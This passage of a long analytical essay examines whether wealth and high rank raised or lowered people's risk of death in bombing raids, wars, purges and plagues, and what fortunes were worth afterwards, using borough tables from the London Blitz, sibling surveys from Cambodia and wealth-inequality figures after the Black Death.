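Even that advantage varied over time. By 9 September every borough in the county had reported some damage, and later that week heavy raids reached Kensington. Borough figures in *Night Attacks on London*, a British government table, imply that between 7 October and 6 November a richer and a poorer group of boroughs each received a little over seven high-explosive bombs per 100 acres. The richer group was Chelsea, Hampstead, Kensington, Paddington, St Marylebone and Westminster, western boroughs with a lot of expensive housing, though all had poor streets too. The poorer group was Bermondsey, Bethnal Green, Poplar, Shoreditch, Southwark and Stepney, which are near the docks or the City, London's financial district.

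The raids later became less evenly spread. By Bryant's figures, the weight of bombs per acre from November 1940 to July 1941 was about 70% higher in the poorer group. More than half of the weight dropped on the western group fell on Westminster, which contained Parliament and most government offices.

### Deaths in rich and poor boroughs

The county council published death rates for the eight worst-hit boroughs in 1940 and in 1944. In 1940, Bermondsey lost 5.2 people per 1,000 and Shoreditch 4.9, but Chelsea, one of London's richest boroughs, came third with 4.8. The rate for the whole county was 2.59. In 1944 most deaths came from flying bombs and rockets, which the Germans could not aim at particular districts. Deptford, a poor borough in the south-east, had the highest rate that year (4.7), followed by Chelsea (3.2) and Bermondsey (2.9). The county rate was 1.85.

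Those lists cover only the worst eight boroughs, but Bryant reproduces wartime counts of bombs, deaths and population for every borough. The rates below use those counts for the Blitz alone. The deaths add up to 12,957, within 3% of the council's total for 1940 and 1941.

| Borough | Bombs per square mile | Killed per 1,000 people living there during the Blitz | Killed per 1,000 pre-war residents | Fall in population by May 1941 |
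|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea | 248 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 51% |
| Westminster | 329 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 46% |
| St Marylebone | 178 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 45% |
| Paddington | 136 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 59% |
| Kensington | 155 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 43% |
| Hampstead | 98 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 38% |
| **Six western boroughs** | 191 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 47% |
| Bermondsey | 373 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 53% |
| Shoreditch | 285 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 55% |
| Poplar | 208 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 59% |
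| Southwark | 342 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 50% |
| Stepney | 442 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 65% |
| Bethnal Green | 242 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 48% |
| **Six poorer boroughs** | 317 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 56% |

The risk of death in the western group was 0.65 times that in the poorer group for people living there during the Blitz, and 0.75 times for pre-war residents. The first figure probably exaggerates the western group's advantage because it uses the average population over the whole period, but many people died in the first few weeks, before the poorer boroughs had emptied. The second leaves out anyone who moved away and died in a raid elsewhere.

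Death rates varied much more among the western boroughs than between the two groups. People in Chelsea, beside the river and next to Westminster, died at more than five times the rate of people in Hampstead, on the county's outer edge. *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), reports that casualty rates in the outermost boroughs were about a third of those in central ones. The outermost boroughs included Hammersmith and Wandsworth as well as Hampstead, so a clerk in Wandsworth was probably safer than a rich person who stayed in Chelsea.

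If better buildings and shelters protected the western boroughs, each bomb should have been less dangerous to the people around it. We can check this by splitting the death rate into two parts:

deaths per person = bombs per acre × (deaths per bomb ÷ people per acre)

The western group received 0.30 bombs per acre and the poorer group 0.50. The term in brackets, which measures the danger of a single bomb after allowing for the number of people nearby, is 0.018 in the western group and 0.017 in the poorer one. On these figures, the western boroughs' whole advantage came from receiving fewer bombs per acre.

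Several things could hide a real benefit from better buildings. Many bombs in the poorer boroughs fell on docks, warehouses or water, where few people lived, which makes the average bomb there look less deadly. The western boroughs also contained hotels, offices and restaurants, and some of the people who died in them lived elsewhere. The City, an extreme case, had only about 6,000 residents, but 204 people died there, or 34 per 1,000 residents. Many were presumably firefighters, workers or people sheltering in Underground stations who lived outside the City.

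Borough rates also don't account for age, and they can't show whether the people killed in Chelsea were householders or servants whose employers had left. No study seems to link individual victims of the London raids to their income or wealth. The borough figures are good evidence that location mattered a great deal, but much weaker evidence about the risk to rich people themselves.

### Cellars, gardens and the Underground

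Middle-class families were more likely to have a cellar they could strengthen, or a garden with room for an Anderson shelter, a small metal hut partly sunk into the ground. Overy notes that shelter was least adequate in the areas with the heaviest bombing. Local authorities mostly built trenches, which often flooded, and brick shelters in the street, rather than expensive deep shelters. Some of the brick shelters had heavy concrete roofs that crushed people when the weak walls gave way. In Bermondsey, where the ground was unsuitable for many kinds of shelter, the council planned to use railway arches.

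Some poor families found their own shelter. *Nights Underground in Darkest London* (Field, 2002) describes the Tilbury, a goods depot in Stepney where as many as 14,000 people slept among crates and rubbish, with a few buckets for toilets. Phil Piratin, a Communist councillor from Stepney, organised a sit-in at the Savoy hotel's luxurious shelter to draw attention to the contrast. Field also writes that badly built working-class houses often collapsed from bomb blasts.

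One reason the borough figures show no sign of better protection may be that many people with access to shelter didn't use it. A census in early November 1940 found that only about 40% of Londoners spent the night in shelters: 27% in household shelters, 9% in public ones and 4% in the Underground. A government survey found that about half of the families who stayed in British cities either could not or did not take shelter. The novelist Vera Brittain described wealthy young people dodging bombs to get from one party to the next. Raymond Daniell, a reporter for the *New York Times*, gave up on shelters after a few uncomfortable weeks and stayed in his flat, reading and drinking.

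A cellar gave some protection from blast and flying glass but usually not from a direct hit. Direct hits killed many people even in deep Underground stations such as Balham and Bank. Better shelters probably saved some middle-class lives, but the effect was too small, or too mixed up with other differences, to appear in comparisons between boroughs.

### Who left, and when

Leaving the city protected people better than any ordinary shelter. In the first days of September 1939, the government moved 1,473,000 people out of British cities, mostly schoolchildren and mothers with young children. In *Evacuation*, another chapter of the same history, Titmuss estimates that about 2,000,000 others in England and Wales left privately that summer. More than half had reserved accommodation at least seven months before the war. In the parts of Devon that took in evacuees, private evacuees outnumbered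 official ones by about seven to one.

These private evacuees were probably better off on average. Titmuss presumes that those who used the official scheme had no friends or relatives in the country, couldn't pay for safety, or didn't want to. The writer Constantine FitzGibbon, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Evacuation in the Second World War*, recalled a constant stream of people arriving at his mother's home in cars and London taxis and offering "absurd sums" for rooms. But nobody recorded the incomes of the two million, and Titmuss admits that he knows nothing about them as a group.

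Most evacuees left in 1939, a year before the heavy raids began. With no heavy raids that year, 88% of the mothers evacuated by the government had gone home within four months, along with 43% of the schoolchildren. A family with a country house, or enough money to keep renting one, could more easily have stayed away until the bombing began. Wealth may have helped most in this way, but there are no figures for how many private evacuees returned.

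During the Blitz, the poorer boroughs emptied faster than the western ones. Stepney had lost 65% of its pre-war population by the end of May 1941, compared with 43% in Kensington, which took in people from other parts of London. Some of this fall came from conscription and earlier evacuation, but bombing also forced many people out. Titmuss calculates that for every civilian who died, 35 lost the use of their homes, at least temporarily. Families who left Stepney because a bomb had wrecked their homes had already faced the danger that richer families could pay to avoid.

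Moving even a few miles outwards in the London region made people safer, mainly because fewer bombs fell there. Each ton of bombs caused about 20 deaths and injuries where more than 40 people lived on each acre, and 2.9 where fewer than five did. But the crowded areas had at least eight times as many people per acre, so each person there was no more likely to be hit by a given bomb.

### Fire in Hamburg and Tokyo

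Bombs hit workers' homes in London largely because the homes were near targets, whereas in Germany the British came to aim at the homes themselves. Overy writes that by July 1941 the Royal Air Force had formal orders to target working-class residential areas. Its crews could seldom hit a single factory at night, but they could hit a large district. Destroying workers' homes was meant to reduce production and morale, and closely packed buildings burned well.

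Hamburg suffered the worst of this campaign. On the night of 27 July 1943, after weeks without rain, 729 bombers dropped more than 2,300 tons of bombs on the city. Most of its fire engines were in the west, where earlier fires were still smouldering. In the crowded working-class districts of the east, separate fires merged into a firestorm, a huge fire that draws in air at gale force. GHDI's *The Police President of Hamburg Reports on the Hamburg Firestorm* (1943) attributes the unusually high number of deaths to firestorms, above all the one that night.

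That summer's raids killed more than 35,000 people in the city, including thousands of foreign forced labourers and more than 5,000 children, according to Gedenkstätten in Hamburg, a guide to the city's memorials. Fire destroyed the districts of Hammerbrook, Rothenburgsort, Horn and Hamm. The authorities closed off the worst-hit areas, and concentration camp prisoners had to build walls of rubble around them (Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme, 2019).

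Most of the deaths were in these eastern districts, so the victims were mainly workers. This was partly an accident, because the planned aiming point was in the city centre and the aircraft dropped their target markers about two miles too far east. A more accurate raid might have killed a different mix of people. Death rates by class are also hard to calculate because many victims were never identified and some, like the forced labourers, weren't ordinary residents.

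The fire also changed which shelters were safe. Many people died in basements from heat or carbon monoxide, although a basement was often the best place to be during an ordinary raid. Even a well-built cellar in Hammerbrook would have given a wealthy family little security. Leaving the district early was much safer. About a million people fled Hamburg during and after the raids.

The American raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 killed more people than all the raids on Hamburg combined. Most estimates of the Tokyo deaths are between 80,000 and 100,000. The target area, in the low-lying east of the city, included some of its most crowded wards, with about 40,000 people per square kilometre. Most residents lived in wooden houses, interspersed with many small workshops that made parts for larger factories. The dead were concentrated in eastern wards such as Honjo, Fukagawa and Asakusa.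 Counts for individual wards are rough because whole families died and fires destroyed records.

The more prosperous hill districts to the west burned later, above all in a raid on 25 May. That raid destroyed a slightly larger area than the March raid but killed only about 3,000 to 4,000 people. Wealth alone can't explain such a large difference. By then many residents of all classes had left Tokyo, and those who remained had learned from the March raid to run instead of fighting the fires. People in the western districts had more than two months to learn this because their poorer neighbours were bombed first.

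### Leaving a war since 2022

Recent wars provide more evidence about who leaves than about who dies. A 2022 survey of more than 11,000 Ukrainian refugees in Germany found that 72% had a degree or a higher vocational qualification, a larger share than in Ukraine as a whole. Education is only a rough guide to wealth, but the result is consistent with people with more resources finding it easier to go abroad. However, when Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, so a rich man of 40 could usually send his family abroad but could not lawfully go with them.

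In early 2024, journalists reported that an Egyptian company was charging about $5,000 for each adult it helped to cross from Gaza into Egypt. Few families could pay that. The route closed in May 2024, when Israeli forces took control of the crossing, so even a rich family had only a few months to use it. Neither war has a known risk ratio, because there seem to be no reliable death rates by household wealth.

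### Hiroshima

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed between 90,000 and 140,000 people, according to figures published with Overy's article. It exploded over the city centre at 8.15 a.m., after the authorities had lifted an earlier air-raid alert, and most people were not in shelters. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), an American government handbook, gives death rates by distance, based on an early, lower count of the dead. Of people within 1 km of the point below the explosion, about 86% died, compared with 27% of those between about 1 and 2.6 km away and 2% of those between about 2.6 and 5 km away.

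Buildings made a large difference to survival. Overall, half the people about 1.3 km away survived the first 20 days. Inside concrete buildings, half survived at only about 200 metres, while for school staff and pupils who were outdoors, the distance was about 2.1 km. The concrete buildings were mostly offices, banks and public buildings. Rich families generally lived in wooden houses, as poor ones did, so a junior bank clerk already at work could have been much better protected than the bank's director, still at home at the same distance.

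Wealth could still have affected survival through location. Suppose 5% of rich people were in the inner zone, 45% in the middle one and 50% in the outer one, compared with 15%, 60% and 25% of everyone else. At the handbook's death rates, about 17% of the rich and 30% of the others would have died, a risk ratio of about 0.6. But at any given distance the two groups would have been equally likely to die, so a rich person who was in the city centre that morning would have had no advantage.

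Leaving Hiroshima before the attack would have protected anyone, and by August 1945 many people had moved to the countryside, including thousands of evacuated schoolchildren. But the city had suffered very little bombing until then, and its residents had no specific warning of the attack. To stay safe, they would have had to live elsewhere for months without knowing whether a raid would ever come. That was easier for families with savings or a second home, as it had been when Londoners left their city in 1939.

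## When high rank raises the risk of death

High status can endanger people in two ways. Some positions carry dangerous duties, which is partly why so many priests and health officials died of plague and so many doctors died of fever in the Irish famine. In other disasters, armed groups single out and kill the rich, the educated or the politically prominent. It's much harder to stop being well known than to avoid a dangerous duty, which people can often refuse or pay someone else to do.

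### Noblemen in battle

European nobles owed their privileges partly to their role as warriors. In *Longevity and the Rise of the West*, Cummins (2014) estimates that about 30% of noble men died in battle before 1550 and less than 5% afterwards. He used the same kind of digitised family trees as in his work on plague. These seldom give a cause of death, so he inferred it from the dates.

If 30 people die at random times in a year, there is about a 70% chance that at least two die on the same day, but only about a 3% chance that at least three do. So if 30 nobles died in a year, three of them on the same day, those three deaths probably had a common cause. Cummins classed deaths on the same day as violent if there was less than a 50% chance of that many coinciding at random.

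Battles almost certainly caused the largest clusters. The trees give an exact date for 148 noble deaths in 1513, and 88 of them fall on 9 September, the day of the battle of Flodden. Of the 154 dated deaths in 1415, 83 fall on the day of Agincourt. If the deaths had been spread evenly over the year, both years would have averaged fewer than one a day.

Smaller clusters are less certain, because an even chance is a generous threshold. A few women appear among the "violent" deaths in every period, which gives an idea of how many false alarms the method produces. The number of deaths required on a single day rises from two in a year with 20 dated deaths to four in a year with 150 and ten in a year with 1,000. The trees cover far more people in later centuries, so the method is more likely to miss a skirmish in 1700 than one in 1300, which exaggerates the decline.

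The 30% figure could also be too high because genealogists were more likely to know the exact date of a man's death if he died in a famous battle. Suppose that 15% of noblemen died in battle, and that exact dates survive for 80% of those deaths but only 30% of other deaths. Battle deaths would then make up about 32% of the dated deaths, more than twice the true share. The decline is probably real, since it matches one that the demographer Thomas Hollingsworth found in the families of English dukes, but the level before 1550 is much less certain.

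Noblemen kept going to war after 1550. Rulers built larger standing armies that relied on infantry and artillery, and nobles increasingly served as officers instead of charging on horseback. Commanding from the rear was much safer, but junior officers still led from the front.

### Officers in the First World War

The British army drew most of its officers from the middle and upper classes. Bailey, Hatton and Inwood (2023), in *Surviving the Deluge*, calculate that in an average month of the First World War, 5.76 of every 1,000 officers died, compared with 3.12 of every 1,000 other ranks. At those rates, an officer who served from August 1914 until the end of the war had a 26% chance of dying, compared with 15% for other ranks, a risk ratio of about 1.7.

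The aristocracy's losses were similar. Alistair Lexden, a historian who sits in the House of Lords, writes that 24 peers died in the war, and that one in five of the peers and peers' sons who served died. *War Losses* (2014), an encyclopedia article from 1914-1918-online, puts the death rate for all the men Britain mobilised at 12.3%, so the peerage had about 1.6 times the average risk. One of the 24 peers, the fifth Earl of Longford, led an attack across open ground at Gallipoli in August 1915. He told his fellow officers not to duck, because the men didn't like it and it did no good.

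Rank also affected who went to war. The historian Jay Winter argues in *British and Commonwealth Historiography of World War I* that a man's risk rose with his social standing because middle- and upper-class men passed the army's medical examination more often and were more likely to become officers. Whittaker (2025) reports figures from Winter's earlier work showing that 41.7% of professional men had enlisted by February 1916, compared with 28.3% of industrial workers. About 44% of the professional men in the army were officers, compared with 9% of engineering workers.

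These figures allow a rough estimate of the difference between the classes:

a class's risk of death = share who served × risk of death among those who served

If the risk in the ranks is 1, the risk for officers is 1.85, the ratio of the two monthly rates. The average risk is then 1.37 for professional men who served and 1.08 for engineering workers. The ratio of these averages is 1.27, and multiplying it by the ratio of the enlistment rates (1.47) gives about 1.9. By this estimate, professional men as a class were nearly twice as likely to die in the war as industrial workers. The estimate is crude because the enlistment figures stop in early 1916, the shares of officers come from men who survived to leave the army, and engineering workers are used to represent all industrial workers.

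The estimate of 1.9 also assumes that professional men in the ranks were in as much danger as the workers beside them, which may be wrong. Bailey and colleagues traced 2,406 ordinary servicemen born in the 1890s to their childhood homes in the 1901 census. Among those who joined the infantry, the sons of white-collar fathers had about a 35% lower hazard of dying in action than the others. Better health or education may have helped them. If professional men in the ranks had the same advantage, the estimate falls to about 1.6.

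A man's branch of the army affected his risk of death much more than his background did. An infantryman who joined at the start of the war and stayed in the army had a 29% chance of dying in action, compared with about 5% in other branches. Bailey and colleagues found no sign that sons from white-collar families were more likely to join the infantry or enlisted earlier. The extra danger for the upper classes therefore came mainly from becoming officers, and perhaps from their higher rate of enlistment. Even so, 1914-1918-online's *Bereavement and Mourning (Great Britain)* reports that most of the dead were working class, with about twenty deaths in the lower ranks for every officer killed.

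Officers didn't always fare worse. Whittaker studied former pupils of Colfe's, a London grammar school, and found that those who became officers died at about the same rate as those who stayed in the ranks. Many of the officers had risen from the ranks, often late in the war, and Whittaker suggests that earlier experience of battle had taught them how to survive.

Bailey and colleagues review mixed evidence from other countries. In a sample of 6,300 Australian soldiers, infantrymen and junior officers were the most likely to die, and an elite education was associated with a higher risk. But among 62,000 soldiers from Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, men with low-status jobs and poor literacy were more likely to die, though the study could not separate officers from other soldiers. Among 2,000 French conscripts, the sons of white-collar fathers were less likely to die, but the relationship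 with a father's wealth was less clear.

### Who had to fight for America

Wealthy families can avoid military duty if the law lets them. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union allowed a drafted man to hire a substitute or pay $300, most of a labourer's annual wages. During much of the Vietnam War, college students could defer the draft.

In 1992, Arnold Barnett, Timothy Stanley and Michael Shore concluded that affluent American communities had lost only slightly fewer men in the Vietnam War, relative to their populations, than other communities. One likely reason is that educated men who served often became pilots or infantry officers, which were dangerous jobs. The finding challenged the common description of Vietnam as a war that working-class Americans fought while richer ones stayed at home.

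Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen reached a different conclusion in 2010, after comparing American deaths in wars from the Second World War to Iraq. According to Bailey and colleagues' summary, the dead came increasingly from more deprived places, partly because of who entered the military. But in the Second World War, soldiers from higher social backgrounds had higher death rates.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a gap can be real and growing but still much smaller than the popular image of Vietnam suggests. Both studies also rely heavily on area-level data. That evidence is good enough to reject the idea that only the poor died in Vietnam, but it is weaker for the very rich, who are too few to have much effect on any town's average.

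### The educated in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, captured Cambodia's capital in April 1975 and ruled until January 1979. They emptied the cities, closed secondary schools, abolished money and forced people to work on collective farms. Heuveline, in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, estimates that out of a population of less than eight million, political events killed more than two million Cambodians during the 1970s, most of them under the Khmer Rouge.

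de Walque (2004), in *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia*, used a national survey from 2000 to study who died. Interviewers had asked 15,557 women about all their brothers and sisters, including when any of them had died. The survey didn't record what these siblings had done for a living. But if a woman grew up in a town, her siblings probably did too, and if she attended secondary school before 1975, the family was probably of fairly high status, because few Cambodian girls did. The table gives the share of siblings who died between 1975 and 1979.

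| Family background | Brothers who died | Sisters who died |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| Urban | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Surviving sister without secondary schooling | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Surviving sister with secondary schooling | 25.5% | 8.0% |

Brothers from the more educated families died at 1.7 times the rate of other brothers. Among sisters, the difference by education could be due to chance. The urban-rural difference was large for both sexes and appeared at every age, but the difference by education was concentrated among adults.

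This suggests that the regime endangered people in at least two ways. Forced marches, hunger and hard labour affected whole urban families, including children. Executions probably account for much of the extra risk among educated men. These deaths reversed the usual peacetime pattern in most developing countries, where urban and educated people have lower death rates than others.

Babies in urban areas and babies whose mothers have more schooling are normally more likely to survive to their first birthday. De Walque found no significant difference in either comparison among Cambodian children born in the 1970s, but both differences appeared among those born after 1980.

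The survey almost certainly understates the danger to educated families. If the Khmer Rouge killed every member of a family, no sister was left to interview in 2000. For the age groups de Walque could check, the survey implies only 28% to 65% of the deaths that Heuveline estimated by comparing the population before and after the crisis. If educated families were more likely to die out, the true gap is wider than the table shows. The table measures schooling and place of origin rather than wealth, so it doesn't give a separate risk for the very rich.

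### Nobles and party leaders

A group can face a much higher risk than everyone else and still mostly survive. During the French Terror of 1793–94, revolutionary courts and commissions tried and executed suspected enemies of the Republic. The historian Donald Greer counted 16,594 death sentences. The Conversation's *The French Revolution executed royals and nobles, yes* reports Greer's estimate that 8.5% of the victims were nobles, 6.5% clergy and 85% commoners.

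Historians' estimates of the number of French nobles range from about 120,000 to 350,000, out of roughly 28 million people. If 8.5% of those sentenced were nobles, about 1,400 nobles were executed, or between 0.4% and 1.2% of the nobility. Their risk of execution was between 7 and 21 times that of everyone else, but at least 98% of them were not executed.

Most executions had little to do with wealth. A law of March 1793 that outlawed people who took up arms against the Republic led to more executions than all the other laws of the Terror combined. Peasants and workers made up almost 60% of those sentenced. The Conversation also gives a figure of 170,000 civilian deaths in the civil wars of the Vendée, a rebellious region in western France. If nobles made up the same share of the civilian deaths as of the French population, adding those deaths to the death sentences reduces the nobles' relative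 risk to between about 1.5 and 2.7.

Under Stalin, members of the Soviet elite were far more likely to be executed than ordinary citizens. In 1934 a party congress elected 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee, which formally led the Communist Party between congresses. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, revealed in 1956 that the authorities had arrested and shot 98 of them, or 70%, mostly in 1937 and 1938. Soviet police records list about 680,000 executions in those two years, or about 0.4% of the population and 0.7% of adults. A Central Committee member was therefore roughly 100 times as likely to be executed as an ordinary adult.

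As in France, most of those who died held no high office. The secret police had quotas for former rich peasants, people with criminal records and other suspects, and also targeted national minorities such as Poles. But the party leaders were few, and Stalin knew them personally and saw many as possible rivals. French courts had no list of the whole nobility, and many nobles lived quietly on their estates or had already left the country.

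### What turns rank into danger

Control over armed force seems to matter most. In Bengal, the police protected people who had food from those who were starving. China's officials were more exposed, because their own policies had caused much of the Great Leap famine, but they still controlled the army and the police. Cambodia's old elite lost this protection when the government's army collapsed in April 1975. Individual Soviet leaders never had it, because the secret police answered to Stalin. Even two former chiefs of the secret police, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, were among those shot.

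The Chinese case suggests that blame alone does not make an elite unsafe. Blame matters more once somebody else has the weapons. The Conversation lists hoarders and profiteers who had made bread more expensive among the targets of the Terror. The blame doesn't have to be accurate. Most of the teachers and doctors who died in Cambodia were not responsible for the civil war or the country's poverty, but the Khmer Rouge saw educated people as obstacles to the society they wanted to build.

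Killers also have to recognise their victims. Haing Ngor, a Cambodian doctor who later wrote about his survival, claimed to have been a taxi driver. British officers in 1914 wore uniforms that made them easy to pick out, with badges of rank on the cuffs. Many later moved the badges to their shoulders, or wore ordinary soldiers' tunics in an attack. Wealth alone is fairly easy to hide, at least for someone who can leave home and dress differently, but a famous name or face is much harder.

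The fourth condition is that someone gains from the deaths of high-ranking people. Shooting an officer could leave an attack without a leader, and executing a party boss removed a possible rival to Stalin. Regimes sometimes spared people whose skills they needed. The Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in 1938, but later put both to work in a prison design office. Both survived, although Korolev first spent months in a labour camp and nearly died.

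People in power have more reason to protect someone who is important to them, but their enemies also have more reason to kill that person. A rich family with no public role might be safer than a minister during a purge, but less safe during a famine if ministers controlled the food.

### Buying a way out

Money can help a family escape persecution, especially early on. Greer counted about 129,000 emigrants during the French Revolution, of whom about 17%, or around 22,000, were nobles. That is more than 15 times the number of nobles the Terror's courts sent to their deaths. Most emigrants were not nobles, so great wealth was not essential. The revolutionary government confiscated the property of those who left, and from 1793 they faced death if they returned.

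The Cambodian survey provides limited evidence that leaving the country improved survival. Among siblings of the 130 women who had moved to their current home from abroad, 5.1% died between 1975 and 1979, compared with 9.6% of the other women's siblings. De Walque doesn't know when these families left, and the survey excludes those who never returned, so the difference is only a rough guide. It also doesn't show whether richer families were more likely to leave. Many refugees escaped to Thailand or Vietnam, which people near a border could reach without much money.

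In Nazi Germany, leaving became more expensive the longer a Jewish family waited. The government taxed emigrants' wealth and let them transfer less and less of the remainder abroad. By 1939, those who left lost nearly all the money they tried to transfer. Rich families could more easily afford tickets and were more likely to have business contacts overseas who could help them get visas. But those who owned a factory or a large house also had more to lose by leaving, which may have persuaded some to stay too long.

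Jews in the Netherlands had much less warning. Germany conquered the country in five days in May 1940, and from early 1941 the occupiers required Jews to register. Of about 140,000 people registered as Jewish, the Germans deported around 107,000, and only about 5,000 of those returned. Money could pay for false papers or a hiding place, and some hosts charged for food and lodging. But a family in hiding also needed hosts who would not betray them, and wealth did not guarantee that.

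Prominence did save one group of Dutch Jews. In late 1942, senior Dutch officials persuaded the Germans to exempt a list of Jews they considered especially valuable to the country, including scientists, industrialists, lawyers and musicians. The Germans held almost 700 people on the list and their relatives near the town of Barneveld, and eventually sent most of them to Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp in occupied Czechoslovakia. Nearly all survived the war, whereas about three-quarters of Jews in the Netherlands died. The group was chosen for its standing and connections, so we can't infer from its survival rate how rich Jews who were not on the list fared.

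German officials also sold temporary exemptions from deportation in return for diamonds, gold or other valuables. They later deported many of the buyers anyway, and the buyers had no court or police force that could enforce the bargain.

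## What wealth is worth after mass death

Wealth protects its owner only while other people will accept it in exchange for food, labour, medical care or armed protection, and then deliver what they promised. Officials who sold exemptions to Dutch Jews often did not honour them. How much a fortune can buy after a disaster depends on what it consists of and which institutions still work.

### What each kind of wealth needs

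The value of a store of grain or fuel depends least on other people. Its owner can use it without a bank or a court, but has to stop others from taking it, and it eventually runs out. Land lasts, but it produces little without workers, seed and tools. A landlord who lives elsewhere also needs tenants who keep paying rent, and courts that will evict them if they stop.

Money is useful only if the people who have food expect to be able to spend it themselves. A bond is a promise to pay money later, so its owner needs a borrower who still has an income, a court that will enforce the promise, and a currency that still buys something when payment is due.

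Company shares need even more to keep their value. A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after paying everyone else, so it loses its value if the customers, employees or suppliers are gone. The shareholder also needs a reliable record of who owns the company and a court that can make its managers obey the owners. Without such a court, a manager who had the keys to a factory and the loyalty of its workers could ignore a majority shareholder.

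The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (1956) considers what would happen to property after an atomic attack on about a hundred American cities. Hirshleifer notes that people elsewhere who owned buildings in a destroyed city would lose them, but people elsewhere who owed money to someone killed there would generally still owe it to the creditor's heirs. The government might suspend debts, and inflation might eventually make them worthless. If the attack killed many people but destroyed little property, the survivors could each own more than before, though Hirshleifer thought it more likely that many would have lost everything.

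In a later article for the online library Econlib, Hirshleifer argues that the trade of food for city goods is usually the first part of a modern economy to break down. Food becomes scarce, the government limits its price, and farmers send less of it to the cities. People turn to barter and illegal markets, or travel to the countryside for food. Hirshleifer considers the price limits the crucial mistake, but Britain controlled food prices throughout the Second World War and still fed its cities. It combined the controls with rationing, subsidies and imports, which a weaker government might not have managed.

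### Land and labour after the Black Death

The Black Death killed people but left fields and buildings standing. Guido Alfani, an economic historian at Bocconi University in Milan, sets out a simple model of the consequences in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*. Total output (Y) depends on technology (A), land (R) and labour (L):

Y = A × Rᵅ × Lᵝ, where α + β = 1

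If landowners and workers are each paid according to what an extra acre or an extra worker would add to output, then

rent per acre ÷ wage = (α ÷ β) × (L ÷ R)

When half the workers die, this ratio halves, so the rent from an acre hires half as much labour as before. But surviving landowners also inherit land from those who died. If a share M of workers and a share m of landowners die, the amount of labour that an average surviving landowner can hire changes by a factor of

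(1 − M) ÷ (1 − m)

If half the workers and half the landowners die, the factor is 1, and the average surviving landowner can hire as much labour as before. If half the workers but only a quarter of the landowners die, the factor is 0.67, and the average surviving landowner can hire about two-thirds as much. In this model, the higher the landowners' survival rate is relative to the workers', the less labour each surviving landowner can hire.

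The evidence on wealth mostly fits the model's prediction that inequality would fall. Historians usually measure it with the Gini index, which is 0 if every household owns the same amount and close to 1 if one household owns everything. Alfani gives these figures, mostly from property-tax records:

| Place | Epidemic | Gini index before | Gini index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prato, Tuscany | Black Death | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) |
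| Santa Maria Impruneta, Tuscany | Black Death | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) |
| Toulouse, France | Black Death | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) |
| Albi, France | Black Death | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) |
| Bergamo, Lombardy | Plague of 1629–30 | 0.723 (1610) | 0.715 (1640) |

Alfani writes in a summary for Economics Observatory, a website that explains economic research, that Europe's richest tenth lost between 15% and 20% of all wealth. Workers were scarce, so their real wages rose in much of Europe. Most places also divided estates among several heirs, which broke up large fortunes. Many people inherited land or houses they could not use and put them up for sale, and better-paid workers had money to buy them.

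The rich became poorer, but most were not ruined. Alfani quotes the historian Walter Scheidel, who writes that English landlords' incomes from land fell by 20% to 30% in the first half of the fifteenth century. Some of the gentry sank into a lower class, but the great lords kept their position on smaller incomes. In some places inequality quickly rose again. By 1402 Prato's Gini index had reached 0.743, higher than before the plague.

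After the Black Death, governments tried to protect employers by passing laws against higher wages, but the laws soon became unworkable and governments repealed them. In sixteenth-century Mexico, however, wages stayed flat even though repeated epidemics may have killed over 80% of the population in some areas. Scheidel attributes this to the Spanish forcing people to work. Wages rose only from the early seventeenth century, when workers had somewhat more freedom. An elite that controls enough soldiers may therefore not need to offer workers anything they want.

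The Black Death affected Spain differently because the country already had plenty of land and few people. Losing workers damaged trade and towns without easing any shortage of land, and rough measures suggest that income inequality rose for about four decades afterward.

### Why later plagues changed so little

The plague of 1629–30 killed as large a share of people in parts of northern Italy as the Black Death had, but it barely affected inequality. Alfani compared infected cities with Cherasco, a Piedmontese town that escaped the epidemic, and found no apparent difference in their inequality trends between about 1600 and 1650. Verona lost roughly 60% of its people without a visible fall in inequality.

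Records half a century apart could miss a brief change, but Ivrea, also in Piedmont, has unusually detailed tax records from 1620 to 1649. Its Gini index fell during the epidemic and by 1632 was above its pre-epidemic level.

Alfani's main explanation is that rich families had prepared. After the Black Death, they increasingly used the *fideicommissum*, a legal arrangement that passed a fixed set of properties undivided from one generation to the next. This kept large estates together when many relatives died at once, and kept land off the market when poorer people might have bought it. It depended on courts that would enforce a dead person's instructions against heirs who wanted to divide or sell the property.

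Wages also did not rise, even in Milan, where the plague killed about 46% of the population. Alfani suggests the plague reduced the demand for labour as well as the supply. It killed skilled workers and the merchants who organised production, and many surviving investors moved their money from manufacturing into land. Northern European competitors had lost fewer people to plague and were ready to take over Italy's markets.

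Alfani acknowledges that much of this account of the labour market is hypothetical. Inheritance arrangements and wages both differed from those after the Black Death, so comparing the two periods can't show how much each contributed. The contrast is still strong evidence that the number of deaths alone does not determine what happens to the rich.

### Fewer poor people

The proportion of English households that could not afford a basic respectable standard of living fell from 41% in 1290, before the Black Death, to 22% in 1381. Higher wages probably explain much of this, but Alfani warns that poverty can also fall because the poor have died.

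He thinks this is the more likely explanation in the Republic of Venice, where the plague of 1630 killed about 40% of the population. Between 1600 and 1650, the share of households without property fell from 3.9% to 2.3%. Among households with property, the share with less than a quarter of the median wealth fell from 19.4% to 11.6%. But wages did not rise, and large estates mostly stayed intact.

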